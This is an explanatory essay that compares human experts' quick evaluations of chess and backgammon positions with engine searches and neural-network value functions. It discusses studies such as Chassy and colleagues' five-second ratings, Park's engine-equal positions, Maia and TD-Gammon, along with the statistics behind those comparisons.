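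Extending the line to an error of zero gives a rating of 4366. The paper calls this perfect intuition, but it would be perfect agreement with Fritz 12, and there is little reason to expect a straight line to hold so far outside the data. The line fits loosely even within the data. Masters were rated about 208 points above candidate masters, but their errors were only 0.06 of a step smaller. A similar rating gap between international and world-class players came with a difference of 0.22 of a step.

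The mean error was also larger in complex positions (1.50) than in simple ones (1.31). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had described expert intuition as an immediate grasp of the whole, which would make the number of pieces irrelevant. In Gobet and Chassy's own theory, experts assemble the whole from familiar groups of pieces, which takes longer on a crowded board. The result favours the second theory, but the engine verdicts used as the reference may also have contributed to the difference. More pieces usually mean more tactics, and an engine that searches ahead will then differ more from any first impression, whether a human's or a network's.

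### Decisive positions and the ends of the scale

Errors were larger in positions where Fritz gave one side a decisive advantage than in balanced ones. Chassy and colleagues suggest that players rarely need to understand extreme positions in depth, because knowing that a game is lost is enough and most people resign before checkmate. They also acknowledge that the pattern could come from having only eight positions per level.

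The scale itself may be a simpler explanation. An answer can be wrong by up to six steps when the correct one is at either end, but by at most three when it is in the middle. Both rules that ignore the board therefore produce larger errors at the ends.

| Fritz's verdict | Error when always answering "equal" | Average error when guessing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 1.71 |
| Small advantage | 1 | 1.86 |
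| Clear advantage | 2 | 2.29 |
| Decisive advantage | 3 | 3.00 |

Players who know something will show a weaker version of the same curve if they pull their answers towards the middle when in doubt. This is sensible under this measure, because a player who cannot decide between "slightly better" and "decisive" limits the worst possible error by answering "clear advantage". But the bounded scale also lowers the error at the ends, since a player who overestimates a decisive advantage has no stronger symbol to choose and still gives the right answer. The larger errors at the ends suggest that caution and misjudgement outweighed this effect.

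The researchers sorted positions by Fritz's evaluation, so the "decisive" group will include some whose advantage Fritz overestimated. A perfect judge would give those positions a milder symbol and be marked wrong. Fritz's errors could therefore explain some of the apparent human reluctance to call a position decisive.

All this affects mean error and correlation with a network differently. If a player halved every advantage, on a scale that allowed half steps, the mean error would be 0.86 levels, but the correlation with the correct values would be perfect. Correlation also depends heavily on how many extreme positions the sample contains. Suppose the levels are numbered from −3 to +3 and a player's impression is the true level plus random error with a variance of 2. In a sample like this one, where all seven levels are equally common, a network that gave the true level would have a correlation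 of √(4/6), or 0.82, with that player. With the same player and network but only the three middle levels in the sample, the correlation would be 0.50. The 16 decisive positions make up 29% of the 56 but account for 64% of the variance in the reference verdicts.

Whether the network's output is in pawns or expected score also matters here, because extra centipawns mean little once a game is decided. *Computers and chess masters*, an analysis of elite players' moves, makes the same point. On the curve fitted to grandmaster games, a three-pawn lead corresponds to an expected score of 91% and a six-pawn lead to 99%. An expert would give both positions the same symbol, and a value network would give them nearly the same number, but in pawns they are as far apart as an equal position and a three-pawn lead. A linear correlation with human ratings should therefore be higher for an engine's expected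 score than for its pawn score.

### Five seconds and a single network evaluation

A judgement made in five seconds is much closer to a raw network value than to a searched one, and there is good evidence that masters need very little time to judge a position. In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) review work that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published in 1946 and conclude that masters reach a first evaluation without any search. In *Quick concurrent responses to global and local cognitive information underlie intuitive understanding*, Nakatani and Yamaguchi (2014) recorded the brain activity of experts in shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, as they looked at positions. After 200 milliseconds, a frontal area responded to positions from games but not to random ones. Temporal and parietal areas showed the same difference after 700 milliseconds.

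Five seconds is seven times as long as the slower of those responses, and the players could keep thinking from memory while they chose a symbol. A strong player could look at a forcing line or two in that time. Chassy and colleagues argue that five seconds is too short to work through a textbook checklist, because counting 24 pieces at normal speaking speed would take longer. But a player without time to list the pieces in words could still check an obvious capture. Chassy and colleagues also think that recognition and search are nearly always interleaved, and they cite evidence that stronger players search more than weaker ones even in five-minute games. Some of the world-class group's advantage may therefore come from fast calculation.

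The raw network value, which comes from a single pass without search, could also reflect some consideration of later moves. Leela Chess Zero's network has earned ratings above 2600 in fast games on Lichess when choosing moves without search, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The paper finds signs of look-ahead in the main body of the network, which the move and value outputs share.

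A chess network's value output still misses a lot. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) compares puzzles with a winning move that the network's move output solves with a group that it fails to solve. The value output gave the side to move an average win probability of 63.0% in the solved puzzles but 21.6% in the others, where it rated a loss as more likely than a win. A grandmaster who overlooks the same tactic in five seconds might well agree with the network, and an engine evaluation that uses search would show that both were wrong.

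The match between five-second ratings and raw values is therefore reasonable but not exact. A careful experiment would vary the time, perhaps from one second to thirty, to see whether human ratings move from the raw value towards the searched one. It would also have to tell the players whose turn it is, since that can decide a sharp position. The network always has this information, but the task description in *Intuition in chess* does not mention whether the players had it.

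### An older engine as the standard

Fritz 12 predates the use of neural networks in leading chess engines, so its evaluations came from a hand-written evaluation function and a search. Chassy and colleagues do not give the depth of that search or the scores that separated one symbol from the next, and both affect which answer counts as correct. ChessBase's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* notes that different programs typically evaluate the same position differently at the same depth, and that evaluations change as the search deepens. If "clear advantage" began at 0.7 pawns, a position that Fritz scored at 0.65 and another program at 0.75 would be a clear advantage only by the other program's score.

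Some evidence suggests that an old engine is good enough. *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches* used Crafty, by then only 24th on a computer rating list, to estimate White's advantage throughout a large collection of games, and checks on subsets with other engines supported its estimates. But that work describes trends over many games, where errors on single positions tend to cancel out. With eight positions per symbol, a few wrong evaluations from Fritz would noticeably affect the results.

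Using a weak engine as the standard also probably penalizes the best players most. According to *AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, a proposal to break ties in tournaments by the quality of play, a top player may have better tactical awareness than a relatively weak engine, or than a strong one on slow hardware. If a world-class participant saw something that Fritz did not, the experiment counted it as an error. This is less likely to happen with today's engines. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* gives Stockfish 17 an estimated rating of more than 3600, against 2839 for the highest-rated human in August 2025. Rerunning the 56 positions through a current Stockfish would show how much of the 1.17 steps is due to the players' errors, and the correction would probably widen the gap between the strongest group and the rest.

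Even with a better engine, the test would still compare the players' first impressions with calculated verdicts. Fritz's scores for the same positions without search would have been a useful comparison. If those scores were also more than one step from its scores with search, the players' errors would look much less like a human weakness.

### Holding's experiments and unfamiliar positions

In 1979, the psychologist Dennis Holding asked players to evaluate positions and found that stronger players gave more correct evaluations. Chassy and colleagues point out that his best participants were in Class A, rated 1800 to 2000. The weakest player in their study was therefore at least as strong as his best. Together, the two studies link rating to the quality of evaluation from club level to the world elite, though Holding's players had three minutes per position and the later group had five seconds.

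In 1982 Holding and Reynolds tested players from novice to expert on random positions, which contain few familiar patterns. According to Gobet and Simon, the players saw the positions for a few seconds and then tried to reconstruct them, and their success did not correlate with their skill. But the stronger players did better when they looked for the best move in these positions. Holding took this as evidence that chess skill depends more on search and evaluation than on memory for patterns.

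Gobet and Simon dispute both halves of that conclusion. They argue that a player recognises patterns in the positions he imagines while calculating as well as in the one on the board, so a memory test on the starting position cannot rule recognition out. Gobet and Simon (1996) also question the memory result, reporting that Lories found an effect of skill with Holding and Reynolds's own positions when players had a minute to look at them. They cite other experiments in which strong players recalled random positions better than weak ones.

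Random positions would be a demanding test of whether experts and networks agree. Like human experts, a value function trained on self-play has learned mostly from positions that arise in sensible games, so that experience would be less useful to either on random boards. If an expert and a network agreed on ordinary positions but not on random ones, their agreement would seem to depend on having learned the same patterns of normal play. If they still agreed on random positions, simpler shared knowledge, such as the value of the pieces, might be enough to explain it. Move choices and recall scores can't be used to test this because neither records who the player thinks is ahead.

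### How far experts agree with each other

An expert's own consistency limits how closely any network can agree with them. Suppose that each expert's rating consists of a part that all experts share and a personal part that varies independently between experts. The correlation ρ between two experts' ratings is then also the fraction of the variance that they share, and a network that reproduced the shared part perfectly would correlate at √ρ with any one expert. If two grandmasters' ratings correlate at 0.6, for example, the maximum for such a network is 0.77, so an observed correlation of 0.70 would be close to the maximum and not a sign of serious disagreement.

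Averaging over a panel raises the limit, because personal variations cancel. With k experts it becomes

√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

which for 17 experts and the same ρ of 0.6 is 0.98. The formula assumes that the network has no way to predict personal quirks. A network trained on one grandmaster's annotations could learn some of them and exceed the limit with that grandmaster.

Since all 63 players rated the same positions, the experiment by Chassy and colleagues could supply the missing ρ. However, their article reports only distances from Fritz, which are a poor guide to distances between players. Two players who are each 1.17 steps from Fritz on average could have given identical answers, or their answers could differ by an average of up to 2.34 steps. If the answers were identical, grandmasters would share a view of these positions that differs from the engine's, and it would be well worth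 testing whether a network shares it. If they were far apart, much of the error would be individual noise, which no network could be expected to match. The data also can't show how consistent each player is, because each player rated each position only once.

### The missing direct comparison

The most direct study would compare a panel of experts' ratings of a set of positions with a neural network's raw values for the same positions. A short search of preprints and of PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, found no such study. The search was too limited to rule one out, since it could easily be in a thesis, a computer-games journal or the appendix of a paper about something else.

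Three papers from that search come fairly close. *ChessGPT* (2023) tests a language model trained on chess games and chess writing. In one test, the model had to classify 3,000 game fragments as worse, level or better for White, with Stockfish 15 providing the correct answers. In another, it had to match 3,000 fragments to the annotations people had written for them. The two tests use different material, so they do not show what the model does when the engine and the annotator disagree. The model also learned partly from annotations, so its agreement with annotators is less surprising than it would be for a network trained on self-play.

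*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a program designed to play like a human, whose value function learned only from the results of games. Its values closely matched a reference evaluator's and predicted results equally well. The paper compares Allie with people on the moves they choose, the time they take and when they resign. Resignation is at least a crude evaluation, since a player who resigns considers the game lost. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions in which the human did. None of these comparisons includes players' own ratings of positions.

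*DeepChess* (2017), the earliest of the three, makes the strongest claim and has the least evidence for it. Its network compares two positions and picks the better one, and its developers found that it often rated attacking chances above extra material. They compared this to the judgement of human grandmasters. In support, they gave a few positions in which grandmasters had made similar sacrifices, but a few selected examples cannot show how often the network and a grandmaster would disagree.

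The direct study would need a network's raw values for the positions and the players' individual ratings. Chassy and colleagues published their 56 positions in the article's supplementary material, so anyone with an open-source network can compute its raw values for them. The article itself does not list the 63 players' individual ratings.

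## Positions engines call equal and the results humans get from them

Researchers have collected few expert ratings of individual positions, but Lichess publishes millions of human games every month, and their results can serve as a rough substitute for human judgement. If White regularly scores more from a position than the players' ratings predict, the position favours White in human play, whatever an engine's evaluation. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, applied this idea to opening positions that Stockfish rates as dead equal. The paper, a single-author preprint from July 2026, has not been peer reviewed. It finds that human results from these positions favour one side, usually by a small amount, and that the same side is favoured when different people play them.

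### Measuring the skew

Park started from 26.4 million Lichess games played in October 2025 between players rated at least 1000. Stockfish 18 then ran a deep search on 7,465 opening positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in the first half of the month and passed a shallower check. Park kept the 1,661 positions that Stockfish scored within 10 centipawns of zero at depth 28 and whose scores at the last three depths agreed to within 50 centipawns. Players reached these positions 16.1 million times in about 9 million games, since one game can pass through several of them. Blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, accounted for 76% of the occurrences.

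White's raw score from a position is misleading if the players who reach it with White are stronger than their opponents. Park therefore fitted a model that predicts White's score from the rating difference, the general rating level and the time control. The position's skew is White's actual score minus the predicted score, averaged over all its games. If the model predicts 0.56 for a game, a White win contributes +0.44, a draw −0.06 and a loss −0.56.

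In blitz between equally rated players, a skew of zero corresponds to a White score of 51.5%, not 50%, because the model learned from games that passed through these same positions, where White has that overall edge. At a skew of −0.015, the two sides score equally. Park counts some such positions as leaning towards Black, so the skews are best read as differences between positions.

### Testing whether it repeats

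Among 1,661 positions, some will show a skew by chance. To check for this, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and kept only games between accounts in the same group, which left about half of the occurrences. Each position then had two skews, one from each group.

The two groups' skews could still agree simply because people who play a certain opening tend to outperform their ratings, which would tilt every position in that opening the same way. To remove this effect, Park subtracted the opening family's average skew from each position's skew, separately in each group. Park then tested whether a position that did better for White than the rest of its family in one group also did so in the other group. A regression slope of zero would mean that the first group's skews do not predict the second's, and a slope of one that they carry over in full. The slope was 0.69 (95% interval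 0.65 to 0.74). When Park shuffled the second group's skews among positions of the same opening, none of 1,000 shuffles produced a slope as high.

Even perfectly stable skews would give a slope below one, because each is estimated from a limited number of games. Park puts the reliability of the first group's skews at 0.655, so about two thirds of the measured variation within openings is real and the rest is sampling noise. If the real variation carried over completely to the second group, the expected slope would equal the reliability. The observed slope is slightly higher, so the data are consistent with this. If so, more games per position should bring the slope closer to one. A comparison with June 2026, which used whole months instead of half the games, gave a slope of 0.904.

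| Comparison, within opening families | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of accounts, October 2025 | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| First and second half of October 2025 | 0.81 | 0.78 to 0.85 |
| October 2025 and June 2026 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| October 2025 and June 2026, only accounts new in June | 1.01 | 0.95 to 1.08 |
| Two groups of accounts, blitz only | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| Two groups of accounts, rapid only | 0.45 | 0.39 to 0.51 |
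| Two groups of accounts, classical only | 0.20 | −0.12 to 0.53 |

Park attributes the lower slopes for blitz alone and rapid alone to noisier estimates, and correcting for reliability brings both back to one or above. Classical games make up only 0.9% of the occurrences, too few for a useful estimate, so it is unknown whether the skews exist in slow games, the kind that annotators mostly write about.

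Errors in the rating model could also have produced stable skews, if it consistently misjudged the players who reach certain positions. Park tested this with artificial positions, each with the same mix of ratings and time controls as a real one but with games sampled from the whole opening. The slope for these positions was only 0.05. Differences in Stockfish's evaluation within the 10-centipawn limits also matter little. An extra 8 centipawns is associated with a score about 0.4 percentage points higher, and the slope is 0.69 after adjusting for the exact evaluation.

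### The size of the effect

The median skew, ignoring its direction, is about 1.8 percentage points. In 71 positions the skew is at least five points in the same direction in both groups, and in four it reaches ten. Park notes that a five-point skew is worth about as much as a 50-point rating advantage. One of the largest skews is in a line of the Englund Gambit, in which Black offers a pawn on the first move, but quiet positions from the Caro-Kann and the Giuoco Pianissimo also have skews of eight points or more.

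Park finds that the 71 positions belong to 46 distinct lines. Successive positions in a forced sequence share nearly all their games, so they are not separate discoveries. Shuffling the skews within openings still leaves about 24 positions past the five-point mark on average, so roughly a third of the 71 could come from skews shared across whole openings.

The Lichess conversion formula equates a score 1.8 points above 50% with a lead of about 20 centipawns, and a score five points above 50% with a lead of about 55. An expert annotator who knew the human results would probably still mark the typical position as equal, and might choose "slightly better" for some of the 71 positions, which are 4% of the sample. Most of the disagreement between Stockfish and human results would therefore disappear on the seven-symbol scale.

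### Leela's cross-check

Park also had Leela Chess Zero evaluate the positions, searching 800 nodes for each. Its evaluations were "concordant" with Stockfish's on 1,660 of the 1,661. The paper counts an evaluation as concordant if |Q| < 0.15, where Q is Leela's value after search, on the same −1 to +1 scale as AlphaZero's. This range corresponds to an expected score between 42.5% and 57.5%.

This definition of equality is loose enough to include the starting position, from which White scores about 54% in AlphaZero's self-play. The permitted deviation of 7.5 points is also four times the median skew, so Leela's values could favor the same side as the human results in most of the positions and still count as concordant. Park set the criterion in advance and calls the exercise a cross-check, not a second verification.

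Two engines can both rate a position close to equal even though human results from it favor one side. But the check clearly separates Leela's evaluation from the human score only for the four positions with skews of ten points or more. For the others, a more informative test would correlate Leela's exact values, both raw and searched, with the skews. It might show that the values of a network trained on its own games partly reflect the human lean.

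### Results are not opinions

Human results measure which side does better, which is one meaning of standing better, but the players may not have had a view about which side that was. Most could not have learned of a typical skew from experience. With few draws, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.49 points, so a player would need about 2,400 games from one position before a skew of two percentage points equaled two standard errors. A skew of five percentage points would take about 400. A grandmaster might still predict the skew by seeing that one side's moves are easier to find. Park has published the positions and their skews, so researchers could ask strong players which side they would rather have in each and compare the answers with the results.

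The results also come mostly from players well below grandmaster level. Skews measured among players rated under 1500 and among those rated 1800 or above have a rank correlation of 0.40, and noise explains much of the gap between that and a perfect correlation. The average skew falls only from 2.8 points in the lower group to 2.4 in the higher. This suggests the skews are not just beginners' mistakes, but 1800 on Lichess is far below the level of the experts in the earlier studies.

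A more serious difficulty is that players choose their openings. Someone who plays the Englund Gambit as Black has probably studied its traps, while the opponent may be seeing them for the first time. Black's good results would then reflect preparation rather than a better or easier position. Subtracting the family average corrects for this only at the level of the whole opening, since players also specialise in particular lines within it. Park therefore makes no causal claim, because the skew reflects both the position and the players who choose to reach it.

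Thinking times raise the same problem. In the positions with large skews, the disfavoured side spent an average of 4.2 seconds on its move and the favoured side 2.5, compared with 3.2 in similar positions with little skew. The disfavoured side may have been slower because its moves were harder to find. But the favoured side also moved faster than normal, as players do when repeating memorised moves. Park concludes that the design cannot separate the two explanations, and plans an experiment that will randomly assign players to both sides of a position.

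A gap between a network's value and human results does not by itself show a difference in judgement, because the network evaluates the pieces on the board and has no information about which player had prepared the line.

### Difficulty as an explanation

If preparation is not the whole cause, one side's moves may simply be harder to find. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, proposes a way to measure how demanding an engine's main line is. For each of the next eight half-moves, let Δ be the gap in centipawns between the best move and the second best. The model assumes that a player finds the best move with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀)), where Δ₀ is the player's resolution, the size of gap that he can reliably see. The entropy of the line is

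S = −log₂ [p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈]

with pᵢ the probability for the i-th half-move. It is zero if every move is obvious and eight bits if every choice is a coin toss. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. If the gap were 30 centipawns at every step, the same line would carry 0.6 bits for the expert, 5.0 for the intermediate player and 6.4 for the beginner.

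The calculation covered about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. Stockfish scored 64% of the positions within a pawn of equality. With the expert setting, lines with more than four bits of entropy are most common when the evaluation is near zero. With the other two settings, they are common from −400 to +400 centipawns. By this measure, equal positions are the hardest for experts, while weaker players find most positions hard. But the three skill levels differ only in the assumed Δ₀, all the games were between elite players, and the paper does not compare entropy with results.

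Entropy also doesn't show which side will have more trouble, because it adds up both players' moves. Computing it separately for White and Black would distinguish the two. Park describes another study in which Barthelemy calculated separate burdens for the two sides in the starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces. Barthelemy compared these burdens with thinking times but not with game results.

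A deeper problem with using entropy to explain skews is that entropy is high when the two best moves are nearly equal, and choosing the worse one then does almost no harm. The dangerous positions are those with a single good move that players often miss, yet Barthelemy's formula counts positions with a large gap between the two best moves as easy. Park's 71 positions fit the single-move explanation better, since Stockfish's preference was concentrated in one move somewhat more often than in the remaining positions from the same openings.

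Multiplying the gap Δ by the probability of missing the best move gives a more relevant quantity, the expected loss Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/Δ₀)). It is small for tiny gaps, because a mistake matters little, and for huge ones, because players rarely miss the best move. It peaks at a gap of about 1.3Δ₀, which is 13 centipawns for the expert and 128 for the beginner. Adding up these losses separately for each side would predict which side the results favor, and this could change with the players' level. Park's data could test the prediction.

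### Value outputs trained on human games

A more direct way to predict human results is to train a network on them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks trained on Lichess games, one for each rating band. Each predicts the next human move and the probability that the player to move will win. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the set with a single network, trained its value output on game results and checked its predicted win probabilities against those results.

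The reference evaluator that Allie matched in the previous section was Stockfish with a search of a million positions. At some stages of the game, Allie's values predicted results better than Stockfish's, but *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* suggests that this may be because Allie also receives the players' ratings. Its advantage therefore doesn't prove that it estimates human chances from the position better than Stockfish does. A fair comparison would give both the same rating information, as Park's model does.

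*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, the current version. Maia-3 takes the position, recent moves and both players' ratings, and predicts a win, draw or loss. The paper focuses on predicting moves, which the largest network does correctly 57.1% of the time. Its figures for predicting results come from smaller networks, which are right in about 63% of test positions. Networks of the same general design trained on Leela's self-play reach 89% on Leela's games. Human games are harder to predict because either player may blunder later, though a different share of draws would also affect the comparison.

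How often a network names the winner is a poor measure of how well it judges equal positions. If White won 52% of games from a position and none were drawn, a network that knew this exactly would name the winner only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The better test is whether the network's average predicted score for each position matches the actual average score.

Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested a value function trained on human games by using it to give advice. They retrained a Leela network on 256 million positions from Lichess games, with the player's rating as an input. In simulated games, they replaced one move with either Stockfish's choice or the move that their network estimated would give the player the best chances. The win rate was over two percentage points higher with the network's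 move than with Stockfish's at a rating of 800, and about 0.3 points higher at 2400. But the same network also played out the games, so the simulation partly tested the network against itself.

Their experiment with people is stronger evidence. Twenty players completed 600 games against the network, starting just after one of the recommended moves or a typical human one. The researchers had picked positions where they expected a gap of at least 20 points in favour of their own advice. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better with that advice than with Stockfish's moves, and at the lowest level the gap exceeded 35 points. At the highest level there was no difference. The kind of move each player received in a position was random, so preparation cannot explain the gap. The weaker players were therefore worse off in the positions Stockfish preferred, at least against this opponent.

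The absence of this gap among the strongest players suggests that an engine's evaluation is a better guide to their prospects than to those of weaker players. Carlson (2026) reports a similar pattern for moves. Carlson's program, *Matilda*, combines candidate moves from Maia-3 with scores from an engine such as Stockfish, and does not use a value output trained on human results. For players rated above 3000 in blitz, it raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1%, and comparisons with and without engine scores indicate that the gain came from the engine. This shows that elite players often choose moves that calculation supports, but it is only indirect evidence of how they evaluate positions.

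According to Park, no one has used any of the Maia networks or Allie to rank positions by which side gets better human results at a fixed engine evaluation. Park's 1,661 positions would make that easy to try. Maia-3's training games end in July 2025, before either of Park's months, so its predictions could be compared with results it has not seen. The reliability of a full month's skews is 0.888, which would limit the correlation within openings to about 0.94. These openings are so common that Maia-3 could do well just by memorising how each position usually turns out. Testing whether it can recognise from the board which side people will find easier to play would require rarer equal positions.

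## Backgammon experts and TD-Gammon

Park's data contain only the players' results, but leading backgammon players have put their opinions on record. In the early 1990s they compared their own moves with those of TD-Gammon, a neural network that Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained on games against itself. In some cases they decided that the program was right and they had been wrong for years.

Backgammon players roll dice to race 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 spaces, called points. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. A lone checker is a blot, and an opponent who lands on it "hits" it and sends it back to the start. The first player to take all 15 checkers off the board wins the stake, or twice the stake (a gammon) if the loser has taken none off. A position's equity is the average number of stakes a player would win from it.

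### Learning from self-play and learning from experts

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a value function with four outputs, which estimate the probabilities that White or Black will win an ordinary game or a gammon. White's equity is White's chance of an ordinary win plus twice White's chance of winning a gammon, minus the same sum for Black.

The network learns by comparing successive estimates. After each move in a self-play game, the training program changes the network's weights w by

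Δw = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

where Yₜ is the estimate at step t, α is a small learning rate, and the gradient ∇Yₖ gives the change in weights that would raise the estimate at step k. The sum runs from the first position to the current one. Suppose White's estimated winning chance falls from 0.60 to 0.50 after a roll. The formula then lowers the estimate for the earlier position, and λ determines how much of the correction reaches the positions before it. With λ = 0.7, the position one step further back gets 70% of the correction and the one before that 49%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Setting λ to 1 amounts to labelling every position with the final result, as AlphaZero's training does.

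In his first experiments, Tesauro gave the network only the number of checkers on each point. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit blots, avoid leaving its own, and build new points. At this stage it gave each feature a fixed value, but later the value depended on the rest of the board. For example, holding the 7-point helps a player who still has checkers to bring home but hurts once the others are home. The network learned these lessons, which human players also learn, without human examples.

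Tesauro's earlier programs learned from people. In *A Parallel Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, Tesauro and Sejnowski trained networks on positions that a human expert had evaluated. Their successor, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games. *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (Galperin, 1994) describes its training data as experts' rankings of moves. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that the program won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad. If a network trained this way chooses the expert's move, that agreement shows only that the training worked.

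After 200,000 games, the self-play network was about as strong as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-crafted features to the inputs for TD-Gammon 1.0, which was much stronger. The former world champion Bill Robertie wrote that the program "has no human knowledge built into it", according to Backgammon Galore's *Learning from the Machine*. That was true of the early experiments but not of version 1.0, which he played in October 1991. Human experts had influenced which features the network received, while self-play determined how much each one counted. Some of the program's agreement with experts could therefore come from its inputs, though they explain its disagreements less easily.

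### What Robertie and Woolsey concluded

After playing 31 games against version 1.0 of TD-Gammon, Robertie estimated that it would lose 0.20 to 0.25 points per game to world-class players. It lost 13 points in 51 games against him, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis, or about 0.25 points per game, which is consistent with his estimate. Version 2.1, which also looked one step further ahead, lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. These scores are weak evidence of playing strength because the result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points even when nobody doubles the stakes, which gives a 40-game total a standard error of about 9 points.

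The players' study of individual moves is more informative. Robertie estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans, and thought it would be the favourite in a long session because it never gets tired. He found minor errors in its endgames and doubling decisions, but credited it with a few new strategies that improved on top players' usual play. A reader commenting on the published match at Backgammon Galore was less enthusiastic, describing its new plays as "some good and some bad".

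Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of the program's games, checking every difficult move with rollouts, in which a computer plays a position to the end many times. He told Tesauro that "its positional judgment is far better than mine". He thought the program was strongest in complicated positions, especially in choosing between bold and safe plays. Humans could still do better where calculation helps, for example when bringing checkers home past a point that the opponent holds. Chess computers of the time were the opposite, strong in calculation and weak in vague positions. Tesauro expected a deeper search to remove many of the program's endgame errors. According to the abstract of *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), TD-Gammon's judgement rivals that of human experts even without lookahead, so search does not account for all of the praise.

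As Tesauro reports them, neither verdict includes a count of how often the program and the expert would have made the same move. He describes only disagreements that were settled in the program's favor, so an agreement rate can't be calculated from those either.

An encyclopedia entry, *TD Gammon*, gives rollout figures for the 40-game session. The program lost 0.163 points per game through inferior moves and Robertie lost 0.188, a difference small enough that the accuracy of the rollouts matters. Through doubling errors, the program lost 0.013 points per game and Robertie lost 0.081. If the rollouts are right, he lost about six times as much as the program through doubling, although he had named it as one of the program's two weaknesses.

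### Rollouts and sampling error

To compare two moves by rollout, a program starts from the position after each move and plays both sides to the end, thousands of times, with different dice. The move with the higher average result counts as better, and the difference between the averages is the size of the error in choosing the other. Only simplified endgames have exact values available, so rollouts became the usual way to judge moves in the rest of the game.

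The average result of n games has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of single results. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, Tesauro and Galperin report a standard error of about 0.02 for 5,000 games, so σ is about 0.02 × √5,000, or 1.4. This is plausible because most games end at plus or minus one point and gammons at plus or minus two.

The two best moves often differ in equity by only about 0.01. Tesauro and Galperin suggest playing 10,000 games or more for each move. With 10,000, each average has a standard error of 0.014, and the standard error of the difference between two independent averages is √2 × 0.014, or 0.020. That is twice the 0.01 difference in equity, so the better move comes out ahead only about 69% of the time. Each move would need about 160,000 games for a difference of 0.01 to equal two standard errors.

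Later programs needed fewer games because they estimated how lucky each roll was and subtracted the luck from the result. According to Backgammon Galore's *Backgammon Articles*, an annotated reading list, 100 games with this technique may give as accurate a result as 2,500 without it. At that ratio, the 160,000 games would fall to 6,400. In a 2013 rollout reproduced in eXtreme Gammon's *Replies to 62$*, 5,184 such games gave an error margin of ±0.008 on a single move.

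### The opening roll of 2-1

With an opening 2-1, both sides of the dispute play the 2 by moving a checker from the 13-point to the 11-point, but they differ over the 1. The "slot" moves a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point and leaves it alone there. The opponent hits it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, but if he misses, the player can usually add a second checker to make a strong blocking point. The "split" moves one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point, which is less risky but gains less.

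Experts used to mostly slot with 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1, and the 20 whom Robertie surveyed in the early 1980s almost unanimously favored it. In 1992 he published a TD-Gammon rollout in which the slot came out worse than the split. Tesauro recounts that a few top players then tried the split and won tournaments with it, and that by 1995 nearly all experts split with these rolls.

Chuck Bower published detailed figures for 2-1 in the newsletter of the Hoosier Backgammon Club (1996). He used two commercial programs, Expert Backgammon and the stronger Jellyfish. Jellyfish was a neural network by Fredrik Dahl, who had followed Tesauro's example. The last column of the table is the split's equity minus the slot's, and standard errors are in brackets.

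| Program and method | Slot | Split | Split's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Backgammon 1.61, rollout | −0.081 (0.011) | −0.001 (0.010) | 0.080 (0.015) |
| Expert Backgammon 2.1, rollout | −0.040 (0.017) | −0.006 (0.014) | 0.034 (0.022) |
| Jellyfish 1.0, rollout | −0.033 (0.014) | +0.001 (0.013) | 0.034 (0.019) |
| Jellyfish 2.01, rollout | −0.009 (0.015) | 0.000 (0.014) | 0.009 (0.021) |
| Jellyfish, network estimate with lookahead | −0.013 | −0.001 | 0.012 |

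When Expert Backgammon 1.61 plays both sides and nobody doubles, a player loses an average of 0.081 points per game after slotting and roughly breaks even after splitting. Splitting's lead of 0.080 points is more than five standard errors. In the Jellyfish 2.01 rollout, the lead is less than half a standard error.

To get the network estimate, Bower had Jellyfish search several moves ahead from the position after each possible roll by the opponent, then combined the resulting evaluations. The estimate differs from the Jellyfish 2.01 rollout by at most 0.004 for either move, well within the rollout's sampling error.

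Jellyfish 2.01 won 50.2% of games with the slot and 49.6% with the other move. If every game were worth one point, 50.2% would give the slot an equity of 2 × 0.502 − 1, or +0.004. The slot's equity was −0.009 because Jellyfish lost more gammons with it than it won. Bower considered the two moves too close to call and advised readers to make the one they felt comfortable with.

### When the arbiter plays badly

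The split's equity hardly changes from one program to the next, but the slot's rises by 0.072 between the weakest rollout and the strongest, nearly four standard errors. According to Bower, this is because the newer programs had learned to avoid losing gammons and to win more often from far behind. A player whose slotted checker has been hit needs both skills. Expert Backgammon 1.61 played such positions poorly, so its rollouts made the slot look worse than it was, and running more games would have reduced the standard error without correcting that bias.

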